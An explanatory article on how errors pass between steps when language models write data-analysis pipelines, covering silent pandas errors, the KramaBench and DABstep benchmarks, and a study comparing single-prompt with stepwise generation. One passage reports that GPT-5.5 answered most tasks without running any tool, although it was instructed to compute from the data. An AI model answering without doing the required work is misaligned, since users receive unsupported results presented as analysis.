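# How errors pass between steps when language models automate data analysis

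## What passes from one step to the next in a generated data analysis?

In automated data analysis with language models, a person describes an analysis in ordinary words, and a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text, including computer code) writes the code to perform it. The request may be as small as averaging one column or as large as a whole study that starts from raw files and ends in a chart. In a whole study, each part of the code has to work with the output of the part before it. For example, one part cleans the data and produces a table, the next summarises that table, and a statistical model runs on the summary.

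A pipeline is a sequence of data-analysis steps in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. An intermediate output is anything one step produces and a later step uses, such as a table, file, variable or single number. The handoff is the passing of that output from one step to the next, along with any knowledge about it. That knowledge is easily lost, because a table doesn't show whether someone has already removed the duplicates or whether a blank cell means "unknown" or "none".

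### An example pipeline

This section follows what each step passes to the next in one simple pipeline, copied from *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026). The pipeline analyses public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. It measures how often government organisations reappoint people to posts they have already held, and tests whether that rate rises or falls with the number of appointments an organisation makes. The data are twelve CSV files (plain-text tables with one line per row and commas between the cells), one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with one appointment per row.

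| Step | Reads | Does | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Combine | Twelve yearly files | Stacks them, adds the year, keeps five columns | `step1.csv`: name, position, org, reappointed, year |
| 2. Mark repeats | `step1.csv` | Sorts the rows and sets `reappointed` to true where the same name, position and organisation have appeared before | `step2.csv`: the same five columns |
| 3. Aggregate | `step2.csv` | Counts appointments and reappointments per organisation and year, then divides | `step3.csv`: year, org, total_appointments, total_reappointments, reappointment_rate |
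| 4. Regress | `step3.csv` | Fits a straight line relating the rate to the number of appointments | `step4.csv`: slope, intercept, standard error, t-statistic, comments on significance |
| 5. Plot | `step3.csv` and `step4.csv` | Draws the points and the line | `step5.png` |

Step 5 draws the chart from the outputs of steps 3 and 4, so a wrong count in `step3.csv` reaches the chart twice, once as a misplaced point and once through the line that step 4 fitted using that point. The line will match the points, and the chart will look normal.

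A few terms of the trade come up constantly. Step 3 is a group-by, which pandas' *Group by*, a guide to the widely used Python library for tables, describes as splitting the data into groups, applying a function to each group and combining the results. A missing value is a cell for which the data hold no entry, such as an appointment with no organisation recorded. A merge matches the rows of two tables on a shared key, for instance the organisation's name, and sets their columns side by side. The example pipeline has no merge, since step 1 only stacks tables on top of each other (pandas calls this `concat`), but it would need one if the analyst wanted to add each organisation's budget. The regression in step 4 fits the line

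rate = intercept + slope × total appointments

by choosing the two numbers that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible in total. The regression slope is the change in the predicted rate for each additional appointment, so a slope of −0.002 means that ten more appointments go with a predicted rate two percentage points lower.

### Files on disk

Intermediate outputs are stored in files, in the variables of a running program, and in the text that the model reads. Files are the most durable because they remain after the program that wrote them ends. A person can also open a file such as `step2.csv` to inspect it.

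A CSV file stores little besides the values, though. The primer on tabular data from W3C, the body that sets web standards, calls CSV "a poor format for data" because it cannot record what type of data a column holds or whether its values must be unique. A separate metadata file can supply both, but without one, the next script has to infer the types. According to pandas' *IO tools (text, CSV, HDF5, …)*, the library's reading function infers each column's type from its contents, leaves dates as text unless the script specifies a conversion, and by default treats empty cells and strings such as "NA", "NULL", "n/a" and "None" as missing values.

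That default can undo a deliberate decision. For example, step 1 might fill the blank organisations with the word "None" so that those appointments form their own group. When step 2 opens the saved table, pandas converts every "None" back to a missing value. The cells are then blank again in the table that step 2 saves, even though both scripts did what their code specified.

### Variables in a running session

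Passing a variable in memory from one step to the next preserves data types that a CSV file loses, so a date stays a date and the word "None" stays text. People work this way in a notebook, a document in which they run blocks of code one after another while the program keeps the results in memory.

Memory lasts only as long as the session, and many systems do not keep a session at all. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each piece of generated code runs in a fresh sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that discards its variables afterwards. The model must then copy the intermediate results back into its prompt or compute them again. The container, or temporary machine, behind OpenAI's Code Interpreter tool expires after 20 minutes without use, and its files and the Python objects in its memory are lost. Anthropic starts a new container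 for each request unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. Python variables carry over between requests only in newer versions of its tool, used together with programmatic tool calling. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) notes that when a session ends, current agent systems discard its complete state, including the instructions, the record of steps and the product.

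Keeping the session alive creates a different hazard, because a second attempt starts from data that the first has already altered. Mao and colleagues' system runs code statement by statement, so when one line fails, the results of earlier lines survive and the model need not start over. But if the failed block had already appended the 2024 file to the combined table, running the whole block again appends it a second time, and step 2 will then mark the second copy of each record as a reappointment.

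A variable's contents depend on which blocks of code ran and in what order, which may not be clear from the code itself. Programmers call this hidden state. Mao and colleagues argue that it is less of a problem for agents than for people, because an agent's history records each block, output and error in the order of execution. The argument is reasonable as long as the model can still read the whole record, but it may not be able to in a long analysis.

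### Text in the model's context

A model's context is the text it can use when it writes the next piece of code. It contains the user's instructions, the code so far and whatever that code printed, but usually not the full table. *AI Data Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a conversational context, which lets a model discuss the data, from a data context, which keeps the tables and variables in memory for further computation. The New Brunswick data contain 3,718 appointments, so if a model has printed only the first five rows of the combined table, its context contains little more than a thousandth of the rows, and the others may look quite different.

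The history of an analysis can also outgrow the model's context window. *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (2026) presents a system that summarises the history when this happens, keeping variable names, dataset identifiers, file paths and intermediate results and dropping conversational filler. This is a sensible choice, since later steps need the kept items to run. But the reason for an earlier choice, such as why the blank organisations should stay in, could be lost if the system classes it as filler.

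Text that stays in the context can also cause errors. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that constraints, variables and conclusions are implicit in the interaction history, with nothing to mark which of them still hold. For example, an instruction to round to the nearest thousand can remain in the context, still executable, after later revisions have made it inconsistent with the rest of the analysis. *StateGuard* therefore records five things for each stage: the current question, its constraints, the variables with their versions, the interim conclusions, and the links to earlier stages. A file like `step3.csv` on its own holds only the current values of some variables.

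### Three ways to generate the pipeline

How much each of these places matters depends on how the model gets the work.

In single-prompt generation, the model receives all five steps in one prompt and writes one script for the whole pipeline, and someone then runs the script. For the example, the prompt would list the yearly files and their columns, describe the five tasks and name the files to produce. The combined table can stay in a variable from the first step to the last. The model also writes both sides of every handoff, so if it names a column `reappointment_rate` in step 3, that name is in its context when it writes step 4. However, it never receives the data or any error message.

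In stepwise generation, the model receives one prompt per step and writes a separate script for each. The prompt for step 3 names `step2.csv` as the input, describes the task and specifies the five columns of the output. The scripts run in order and pass data only through files, so any information about step 2 that step 3 requires has to be in the file or in the prompt. Cui and Alexander call this "multi-step" prompting, as opposed to "single-step" prompting.

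An agent is a model that runs its own code, sees the result and decides what to do next. Most single-agent designs for data science repeat a loop of thought, action and observation, according to the survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In the example pipeline, an agent might open the 2013 file, print a few rows, notice that some organisations are blank, stack the twelve files and compare the number of rows with the sum of the yearly counts before moving on. It might also skip the comparison, since the loop doesn't require it. Some systems split the job between two models, a planner that writes out the next step and an executor that carries it out, which adds a plain-text handoff between them.

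Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, write an agent's run as a sequence

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

where a is an action, o the observation that comes back, D the state of the data after the action, and R the final product. The observation is only a partial view of the data state. The agent chooses its next action from the history of the run, but the code it writes operates on D, and the two can drift apart without the agent noticing.

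### Explicit failures and silent errors

An explicit failure announces itself, for example through a crash or a missing file. In step 3, these two lines produce one:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("step2.csv")
df.groupby(["year", "organisation"]).size()
```

The column's name is `org`, so Python stops with an error that names the missing column. With the name corrected, the code runs:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("step2.csv")
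df.groupby(["year", "org"]).size()
```

It returns a tidy table of counts that leaves out the appointments with no organisation. According to the pandas reference page for `groupby`, the function by default drops every row whose group key is missing, and a script has to set `dropna=False` to keep them. In one example on the page, the last column of four rows adds up to 12, but after grouping on a column with one blank, the sums add up to 8. No warning appears. If the analyst wanted those appointments counted, as in the case of the "None" labels above, the result is a silent error, a wrong result delivered with no sign that anything failed. In the New Brunswick files, about 56 appointments, or 1.5 per cent of the records, lack an organisation.

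Merges can also produce wrong data without raising an error. When a key that should be unique appears twice in one table, each matching row in the other table comes out twice. The `merge` function in pandas can check that keys are unique and raise an error if they aren't, but only if the script enables the check.

Even when a step crashes, the mistake may be in an earlier step. Suppose step 3 writes its rates as text, "25%" instead of the number 0.25. Step 3 finishes without an error. Step 4 then crashes when it tries to fit a line to the text, and the error message points to a correct line of code in step 4. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that an explicit error often shows only a downstream symptom and gives little evidence of which earlier step caused it.

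If the later step does not crash, its output may still be wrong. For example, a regression that correctly fits a line to a table with 56 appointments missing can return the wrong slope. That slope is an inherited error, meaning a wrong result from a correct step that used a wrong intermediate output. Some papers call it a cascade error. To test step 4 on its own, an evaluator can replace the model's intermediate data with the correct data, called the reference state.

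### Four measures of a generated pipeline

Cui and Alexander score generated pipelines on four measures, whose names are also useful outside their study. Completion is whether the code runs and produces the expected output files. Validity is whether an output has the required columns, data types and value ranges. Concordance is whether an output matches that of a human reference analysis. Consistency is how far repeated runs of the same set-up produce the same output.

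Validity and concordance are easy to confuse. The table below shows one row of `step3.csv` as three scripts might write it, with invented figures.

| Source of the row | year | org | total_appointments | total_reappointments | reappointment_rate | Valid? | Concordant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2014 | Health | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | yes | (reference) |
| Script A | 2014 | Health | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | yes | no |
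| Script B | 2014 | Health | 40 | 10 | 25% | no | no |

Script A's row has the right columns, whole-number counts and a rate between 0 and 1, so it passes every format check. It differs from the reference because Script A counted four returning members as new. Their names contain stray spaces in an earlier file, and Script A, unlike the human analyst, did not remove them before matching. Script B did the arithmetic correctly but got the format wrong, and only its mistake is likely to stop step 4.

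Cui and Alexander note that an output can differ from the human reference without being wrong. If the instructions had said nothing about spelling or blanks, two competent analysts could have produced different tables. The paper's comparison requires table values to be identical after rounding, but for the chart it checks only that an image file exists.

Cui and Alexander compute completion over all runs, but validity and concordance only over runs that produced a file. If four runs out of ten finish and all four match the reference, completion is 40 per cent and concordance is 100 per cent, so each number is of little use without the other. For consistency, they take the most common output among the ten runs and calculate the share of outputs that match it, which is 0.7 if all ten runs finish and seven agree. This calculation doesn't use the human reference, so ten runs that all drop the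 blank organisations in the same way score 1.0.

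## How accurately do current models complete multi-step analyses?

KramaBench is a widely used benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with known answers, for multi-step data analysis. The best agents scored 81 to 82 per cent on it in October 2026, slightly above the 77 per cent scored by human data scientists. The best agent using models from early 2025 had scored 56 per cent. On DABstep, a benchmark of questions about card payments, the top score on the hard questions rose from 15 to 90 per cent in about a year, though the leading system had prepared for those questions. Both benchmarks mainly grade the final answer, so a high score doesn't show that every intermediate output was right.

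### What the benchmarks ask

In *KramaBench*, Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) collected 104 tasks over about 1,700 files in six domains: archaeology, astronomy, biomedical research, environmental science, legal discovery and wildfire prevention. They reproduced findings from published studies and reports and turned them into questions. A second person then solved each task independently, and a third compared the two solutions. The system under test receives the question and all the files for that domain, and must work out which ones it needs.

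One environmental task concerns Bucks Creek Beach in Chatham, Massachusetts. The analyst must find how often bacteria exceeded the limit there in June, July and August 2016, filling missing values with the median for the same month in other years. A solution has to:

1. find the two relevant files among 37;
2. pick out the rows for this beach, although the name column mixes beaches with sampling points, as in "Cliff Pond (DCR) @ Main";
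3. recognise that the letter "M", buried in the data, marks a missing value;
4. compute each month's median from the years that have data, and fill the gaps;
5. calculate the rate for the three months.

An error in step 3 is easy to miss, because a script that discards any value it cannot convert to a number would never fill the gaps but would still return a plausible rate. In Lai and colleagues' tests, a system that rewrote its script after seeing error messages did not connect the errors with the "M", but an agent that went back to the data did.

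KramaBench has three levels of scoring. The main one compares the final answer with the reference answer. Lai and colleagues use "key functionalities" to mean the operations they consider necessary in any correct solution, and the pipeline design score is the share of these that appear in the system's pipeline. For the sub-task score, the system answers 633 smaller questions, about six from each full task, such as how many beaches there are.

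Final answers can earn partial credit. For tasks with an approximate numeric answer, the score is

1 / (1 + relative error)

so a result 25 per cent too high still scores 0.8. A score of 82 is therefore an average of marks, and the share of fully correct answers may be lower.

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes et al., 2025) is a stricter benchmark, with 450 questions drawn from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen. Most of the 72 easy questions need only one table. The 378 hard ones require combining a table of transactions with a table of fee rules and a manual that explains them. Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a list. A program checks the model's answer against it, allowing for differences in format.

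In task 1278, the agent must find the average fee that the card scheme NexPay would charge for a credit transaction of 50 euros. To do this, it selects NexPay's fee rules, keeps those that cover credit transactions, calculates the fee under each and takes the average. According to the manual, a blank in a rule's credit column means the rule applies to both credit and debit. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, shows that an agent that keeps only the rules marked "true" loses the blank ones and gets 0.353053 instead of 0.352294. This is the same kind of silent error as the dropped organisations in the New Brunswick example. DABstep scores this answer as zero, while KramaBench's formula for approximate numbers would score it as 0.998.

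### Scores on KramaBench

The table combines results from Lai and colleagues with results from *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven newer models. All figures are percentages.

| Set-up | Model | Final answer | Pipeline design | Sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script, from the question and file names | o3 | 5.9 | 39.8 | 10.7 |
| One script, with samples from each file | o3 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 17.3 |
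| Script revised after running it | o3 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 22.1 |
| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | – | – |
| Agent | GPT-6 Astra | 81.0 | 45.7 | – |
| Agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.4 | 35.8 | – |
| Nine data scientists | – | 76.8 | – | – |

Models almost always failed when they wrote a whole pipeline without seeing any data. They did better when given samples from the files, execution results and error messages. Lai and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to the agent's repeated cycle of looking and acting, but the size of that improvement varied greatly between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 8.3 with the revised script to 55.8 as an agent, while OpenAI's o3 rose only from 25.0 to 28.1.

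Crashes also lowered some models' scores. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a system that plans a pipeline in stages scored 44.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.7 per cent with the older GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, 40 per cent of the tasks crashed and the system scored 44.4 per cent on the rest, so crashes account for most of the difference.

Sourati and colleagues gave every model the same tools and up to 300 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 79, just behind the two leaders, and the other four models scored between 21 and 50. GPT-5.5 scored 22, apparently because it answered 89 per cent of the tasks without running any tool, despite being instructed to compute its answers from the data. GPT-5.4 also tended to answer without running tools, but its score rose from 37 to 72 when the researchers turned on its reasoning.

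Reasoning effort also affects the accuracy of the strongest models. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of company data workflows, Opus 5.5 scored 17 points higher at medium reasoning effort than at low, and gained about 10 more points at higher settings. A score applies only to the configuration tested, and the same model may do much worse in a product that limits its reasoning effort to save money.

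### The comparison with people

The human score of 76.75 comes from nine data-science practitioners, who worked on the tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems, with the full set of files. They were not necessarily experts in fields such as archaeology or astronomy, and their results ranged from 58 per cent in archaeology to 100 per cent in biomedical research. Lai and colleagues averaged the scores of most of the AI systems over repeated attempts, but did not do this for the human scores.

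The task counts also differ slightly. The human scores for the six domains average to 76.75 only if astronomy counts as ten tasks, but Lai and colleagues list twelve, so that average probably covers 102 tasks. This hardly changes the result, and sampling error matters more. With about a hundred tasks, a score near 80 has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, and a lead of five or six points is well within that margin.

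Models may also already know some of the answers, since the tasks come from public studies. Lai and colleagues tested this by replacing real names and numbers with invented ones, so that a correct pipeline would still work but a remembered answer would not. The Claude 3.7 agent's score fell from 55.8 to 12.8, while that of o3 with the revised script fell only from 25.0 to 23.0. Invented place names also remove legitimate background knowledge, such as the geography that helps a person decode the beach names, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone. Still, guessing or recall seems to work sometimes, as GPT-5.5 averaged 19 per cent on the KramaBench tasks that it answered without opening a file.

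The best agents now seem to perform about as well as data scientists on KramaBench. Showing that they perform better would require more people, repeated attempts and the new models' scores on the disguised tasks.

### Scores on DABstep

The often-quoted 14.55 per cent from 2025 is o4-mini's score on the hard questions alone. The same agent answered 76.39 per cent of the easy questions correctly. Across both sets, it got 110 of 450 questions right, or 24 per cent.

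NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) reports 89.95 per cent on the hard questions, and in September 2026 Ye still listed that system at the top of the validated leaderboard. In a long preparatory stage, a strong model solves a batch of practice tasks, checks its work against the known answers and distils its code into a library of reusable functions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then uses those functions to answer the test questions in about 20 seconds each. Afterwards, a strong model compares the smaller model's answers across similar test questions and adds its findings to the smaller model's prompt.

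Preparation helps so much here because the questions are repetitive. Egg and colleagues produced the 378 hard questions from 23 core ones by changing merchants, months and thresholds. Ye built two database views (stored queries) from a written description of the fee rules, and the views returned the expected answer to all 176 questions they covered, without an agent.

The vendor paper *Towards a Context Layer for Self-Improving Data Agents*, by Döhmen, Matson and Tigani, reports that adding documentation, views and macros raised accuracy on the hard questions from 29.8 to 93.2 per cent. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* reports reaching 100 per cent by having a cheap model answer the questions and a stronger one read the mistakes and rewrite the documentation, repeating this until no errors remained. Because the documentation was rewritten to fix errors on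 the same questions, that score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

NVIDIA's own comparison run is a better guide to how accurate an agent is when it works out each task from scratch. In that run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 got 66.93 per cent of the hard tasks right, still more than four times the 2025 figure. *Data Agents* (2026) reports 50.79 per cent for another general system. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has stopped accepting validation requests ahead of a second version of the benchmark.

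Ye's experiments help to explain why the questions are hard. With the whole manual pasted into the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50.3 per cent of the hard questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 23.8 per cent. When the agents could instead look up the rules one at a time, in a structured description based on the manual, they scored 77.4 and 68.4 per cent. Some questions required six particular conditions in the query. With the pasted manual, both models wrote all six in only 4 per cent of cases. With the lookup, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 98 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 55 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the description itself, since it settles a few points that the manual leaves open. Still, the models often had a rule in their context and wrote code that didn't apply it.

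Longer reasoning remained difficult even with the lookup. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 94.9 per cent of questions that apply the fee rules directly, but 56.1 per cent of those that add a hypothetical change, such as a merchant switching business category, or an optimisation.

### Right answers with low scores for pipeline design

On KramaBench, the pipeline design score has little relation to the answer score. When o3 wrote a script without seeing any data, it scored 39.8 for design and got almost no answers right. Opus 5.5 scored 35.8 for design and 82.4 for its answers. The two studies may have judged the pipelines somewhat differently, so the four-point gap in design scores means little, but a useful measure of design should show a much larger gap between these two cases.

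Lai and colleagues used the o3 model to draft the list of key functionalities from the reference solution, and people then edited it. A language model judges whether a pipeline covers each item. The list was intended to include only steps that every correct solution needs, but an agent reached the right answer in four cases out of five while covering about a third of the steps. Either the list contains steps that a good analyst can skip, or the judge misses steps that the agent did take, or the agent found some answers without a proper pipeline.

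All three probably contribute, but missed steps seem the most likely main cause. Lai and colleagues give identifying the temperature column as an example of a key functionality. An agent can do that by printing a few rows, and its final code then simply uses the column. The prompt for the o3 scripts, however, told the model to break the task into parts before writing code, which naturally produces something like a list of steps. Guesswork cannot explain most of the gap, because answers given without any tool were right only 7 per cent of the time across the five benchmarks in Sourati and colleagues' study. They also found that process scores can move in the opposite direction to accuracy, for example when several agents share the work.

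The sub-task scores are also puzzling, because o3 got 25 per cent of whole tasks right but only 22 per cent of sub-tasks. If all six sub-tasks were necessary and independent, a system with that sub-task score would solve a whole task about once in 9,000 attempts (0.22⁶). Some sub-questions may be harder to interpret out of context. For example, both systems failed "How many beaches are there?" because the answer depends on whether two sampling points count as one beach. The system also answers the sub-questions separately, so the score doesn't show whether the intermediate outputs were correct in the run that produced the final answer.

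Resemblance to a reference is therefore a poor way to judge a chain. Checking the final answer is better, but the answer can be right when the data behind it are wrong. For example, a pipeline that loses the 56 records without an organisation may well still identify which organisation in New Brunswick made the most appointments, but its table will mislead whoever uses it next. If people will reuse the intermediate tables, an evaluator has to compare those tables, as Cui and Alexander do when they measure concordance.

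### Which operations go wrong

Finding the files is a smaller problem than analysing them. When Lai and colleagues supplied only the files that each task needed, the scores of two agent systems based on Claude 3.7 rose by 5 to 7 points. The o3 system with the revised script gained 19 points, perhaps because it received only a fixed sample of each file and could not request more. In *SANA* (2026), which used 83 KramaBench tasks, an idealised version of the data-analysis component raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 24 points, while ideal search raised it by only 2.

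Within the analysis, arithmetic causes few of the errors. Sourati and colleagues classified 790 wrong values that agents gave after inspecting the data, across several benchmarks:

| Cause | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Wrong slice of data, such as a wrong column or filter | 40.5% |
| Misread documents or web pages | 26.4% |
| Failure to produce the answer, such as code that never ran | 16.4% |
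| Wrong computation | 9.1% |

The labels are approximate, since the three models that assigned them agreed only moderately. But the main pattern is plausible, because choosing a column or a filter requires knowing what the data mean, while the programming library does the arithmetic. In one case, Opus 5.5 reported a region's research intensity using an average already stored in the data instead of computing it from the totals, even though its own alternative calculation had produced the right value. For the three strongest models, the agent's output contained the correct value in 32 per cent of such errors.

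These categories do not map neatly onto cleaning, joining, aggregating, statistics and plotting. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) is closer to that division, since it lists the skills each task requires and scores different outputs differently. It compares tables cell by cell, allowing small numerical differences, grades predictive models by measures such as their error, and checks both the data and the settings behind a chart. Its chart check improves on Cui and Alexander's, which only tests whether an image file exists.

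### Errors in the benchmarks

Reference answers can depend on choices that the instructions leave open. DABstep's manual defines a blank field in a fee rule as "all values", but some columns use an empty list instead, which the manual never mentions. Ye found that treating the empty list differently changes the answer to 87 of 97 questions in one group. The questions are still fair, because an agent can work out the convention from the data, but a wrong answer may come from interpreting the empty list differently rather than from failing to carry out the steps.

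Grading can be wrong in either direction. Ye found five DABstep answers that the official grader had accepted but manual checking showed to be wrong. For KramaBench's free-text answers, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators 84 per cent of the time. *ELT-Bench-Verified*, a paper on a benchmark for pipelines that extract, load and transform data, argues that benchmark flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. Such flaws matter more than they did in 2025 because the best models now score near 80 or 90 per cent, and the flaws may account for a sizeable part of the remaining errors.

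KramaBench and DABstep also use fixed sets of files, whereas many real pipelines run repeatedly as data are added. *ArrivalBench* (2026) argues that pipelines written by agents can be correct on the first run and go wrong when new data arrive.

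## Is one prompt for the whole pipeline more reliable than one prompt per step?

In February 2026, Cui and Alexander compared the two approaches on the New Brunswick pipeline and found that single-prompt runs finished more often than stepwise runs. Part of the difference comes from one model that mishandled a file path in every stepwise run, an easily fixed fault in the handoff between steps. Finishing also doesn't guarantee a stable conclusion. Some single-prompt runs, but no stepwise runs, produced regression results that could be mistaken for a significant effect.

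### The models and the prompts

Cui and Alexander tested six models, two from each of three companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and Google's Gemini Pro 3 and Gemini Flash 3. They tested each model with both prompting strategies at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with ten independent runs of every combination, for 480 attempts in total. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At 0 it almost always picks the most probable one, and at 1 its replies vary more.

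Not every model accepts these settings. GPT-5-mini allows only its default temperature of 1, so all its runs, 40 per strategy, used that value. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its built-in reasoning is off. Gemini Pro 3's reasoning cannot be turned off, so Cui and Alexander gave it a minimal reasoning budget. Given how much reasoning helped GPT-5.4 on KramaBench, the results may understate what these models can do in ordinary use. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the leaders on that benchmark.

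Every prompt opens with the same instruction, that the model must reply with only a Python script, beginning with an import line and ending with the line that starts the program. This leaves no room for the model to ask where a file is or mention an assumption. The single prompt joins the five task descriptions under this instruction, so both strategies give the model the same information about the tasks.

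The prompts are quite specific about files and columns and less specific about some of the decisions an analyst would have to make:

| Step | What the prompt specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combine | The location of the yearly files and their 16 columns; the five columns of `step1.csv`, any of which may be blank | Whether to tidy the spelling of names |
| 2. Mark repeats | A sort by name, position, organisation, year and existing flag; `reappointed` becomes true when a combination is not appearing for the first time | What happens to flags that are already true; whether two blank organisations count as the same one |
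| 3. Aggregate | One row per year and organisation in `step3.csv`, with two totals and a rate | Whether the blanks form a group |
| 4. Regress | An ordinary least-squares regression of the rate on total appointments; eight columns in `step4.csv`, including comments on statistical and economic significance | What size of effect matters economically |
| 5. Plot | A scatter plot in `step5.png`, coloured by year, with the line drawn from the slope and intercept in `step4.csv` | Most of the layout |

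Step 2 shows how much can depend on such a gap. In the source data, 874 of the 3,718 records already carry a reappointment flag. Suppose someone took up a post in 2010 and the government reappointed them in 2014. The record for 2014 says "reappointed", but it is the first one for that person in files that start in 2013. A script could handle the flag in either of these ways:

```python
repeat = df.duplicated(["name", "position", "org"])

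df.loc[repeat, "reappointed"] = True   # keeps the old flags
df["reappointed"] = repeat             # overwrites the old flags
```

The first version still counts the 2014 record as a reappointment, while the second counts it as a new appointment. The first version is closer to a literal reading of the prompt, but the second is shorter and looks just as reasonable. Both write a table with the right columns and types.

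### Completion, validity and concordance

The difference was most extreme for Gemini Flash 3, which completed the pipeline in every run with a single prompt and in no runs with stepwise generation. All 40 stepwise runs completed step 1 but failed at step 2, where the script mishandled a file path.

This failure lowers the overall stepwise completion rate by almost 17 percentage points, because Gemini Flash 3 accounted for 40 of each strategy's 240 runs and completed none of its stepwise runs. The model made the same mistake repeatedly in those 40 runs. A reader who saw only the pooled rates might wrongly conclude that splitting up the work makes models generally less dependable.

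Validity was almost always high in both strategies. The models are evidently good at following a format that the prompt spells out.

Concordance with the human analysis was lowest at steps 2 and 3, where the prompts are most open to interpretation. The measure is also strict at these steps. The step 2 table has 3,718 rows, and a single different flag breaks the match. The step 3 table should have about 200 rows, since an average of 17 organisations made appointments in each of the 12 years. Step 4 produces only a few regression results, and rounding may hide small differences in the tables used to compute them.

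The regression slopes fell into clusters, which would make sense if the scripts differed in a few yes-or-no decisions. For example, a script can keep or overwrite the old flags, and keep or drop the blank organisations. Those two choices allow four versions of `step3.csv` and so up to four slopes, however many times the model runs.

The t-statistics matter more to anyone who wants to use the analysis. A t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and analysts conventionally call a slope significant when its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2. Only some of the single-prompt runs gave values that could suggest significance. Someone who ran the prompt once might therefore have reported that larger appointing bodies reappoint people at a different rate than smaller ones, while someone else with the same prompt and data found no significant difference.

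Some of the difference between the two sets of slopes could come from the mix of models rather than the single prompt, because all the completed runs of Gemini Flash 3 used a single prompt. Even so, the result weakens the case that the strategy with more completed runs is also the safer one to draw conclusions from.

### How failures add up over five steps

There is a familiar argument that long chains are fragile. If each of five steps runs with probability 0.95, and the steps fail independently of one another, the probability that all five run is

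0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so almost a quarter of the chains break even though each step looks dependable. With ten steps, the figure is 0.60. For five steps to reach 95 per cent as a chain, each one has to run about 99 per cent of the time.

This is a reason to worry about long pipelines, but not in itself a reason to prefer a single prompt, because a single script contains the same five operations and a crash in any of them stops it too. A single prompt is more reliable only if stepwise generation adds failures of its own. Stepwise generation does add some opportunities for failure, because the later scripts have to open an intermediate file five times in all (step 5 opens two), and each script must find the right file in the right place. If each opening worked 99 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate would fall by about 5 percentage points, far less than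 the total collapse of Gemini Flash 3.

The calculation cannot describe that collapse because it assumes independence. A formula that always holds is

P(all five run) = P(1 runs) × P(2 runs, given 1) × … × P(5 runs, given 1 to 4)

For Gemini Flash 3 under stepwise generation, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0, so the product is 0. The later factors do not affect the result, since no run reached those steps.

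Treating such a failure as random noise gives wrong answers even for the average. Suppose the other five models had never failed. The file from step 1 would then exist in every stepwise run, and the files from steps 2 to 5 would each exist in five-sixths of them. Multiplying these rates gives

1 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.48

but the true share of finished runs would be 0.83. The multiplication counts the same missing file four times, because steps 3, 4 and 5 are absent only where step 2 had already failed.

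If each of five steps fails in 5 per cent of runs, between 75 and 95 per cent of runs will finish. The figure is 75 per cent if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 95 per cent if all five steps fail in the same runs. If the steps fail independently, it is 77 per cent, near the bottom of the range.

The distinction also determines what to do about a failure. If a chain fails at random 23 per cent of the time, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to about 95 per cent. Gemini Flash 3 had 40 attempts, and more would not have helped, but adding a line to the prompt with the file's full path probably would have.

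### A problem of splitting or of the handoff

Cui and Alexander's prompts for steps 2 to 5 do not include the script that wrote the input file. The raw files are in a folder called `prompt_raw_data`, but intermediate files such as `step1.csv` are named without a folder, so the model has to guess where they are. A script might, for instance, look for `step1.csv` in `prompt_raw_data` when step 1 had saved it somewhere else.

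In a single script, the same guess would do no harm, since the model would use the same odd folder for saving and reading.

This suggests that the handoff was underspecified and that Gemini Flash 3 filled in the missing details badly. Dividing the work into five tasks exposed the omission but need not have caused a failure, because the five prompts could have included full paths and still been stepwise generation.

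Some evidence points the other way. All six models received the same prompts, so a mistake that one model made in every run points to a habit of that model as much as to a fault in the wording. People who split up a job also seldom think of every detail the next step needs. If people who write one prompt per step usually leave out such details, then the lower completion rate is a real drawback of that approach, even if it is avoidable.

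The experiment has other features that limit what it can settle:

- Nobody ran the code and sent the error back to the model. A missing file is an explicit failure with a clear message, and an agent that can repair its own code would have a good chance of fixing it.
- Since concordance ignores runs without a file, the stepwise figures from step 2 onward leave out Gemini Flash 3.
- All 480 attempts use one dataset and one wording of the tasks. They give a good picture of how much the models vary on this pipeline and very little information about other pipelines.

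Adding more runs would not remove this last limit. For that, someone would have to vary the pipeline and the prompts.

### The same request in one message or several

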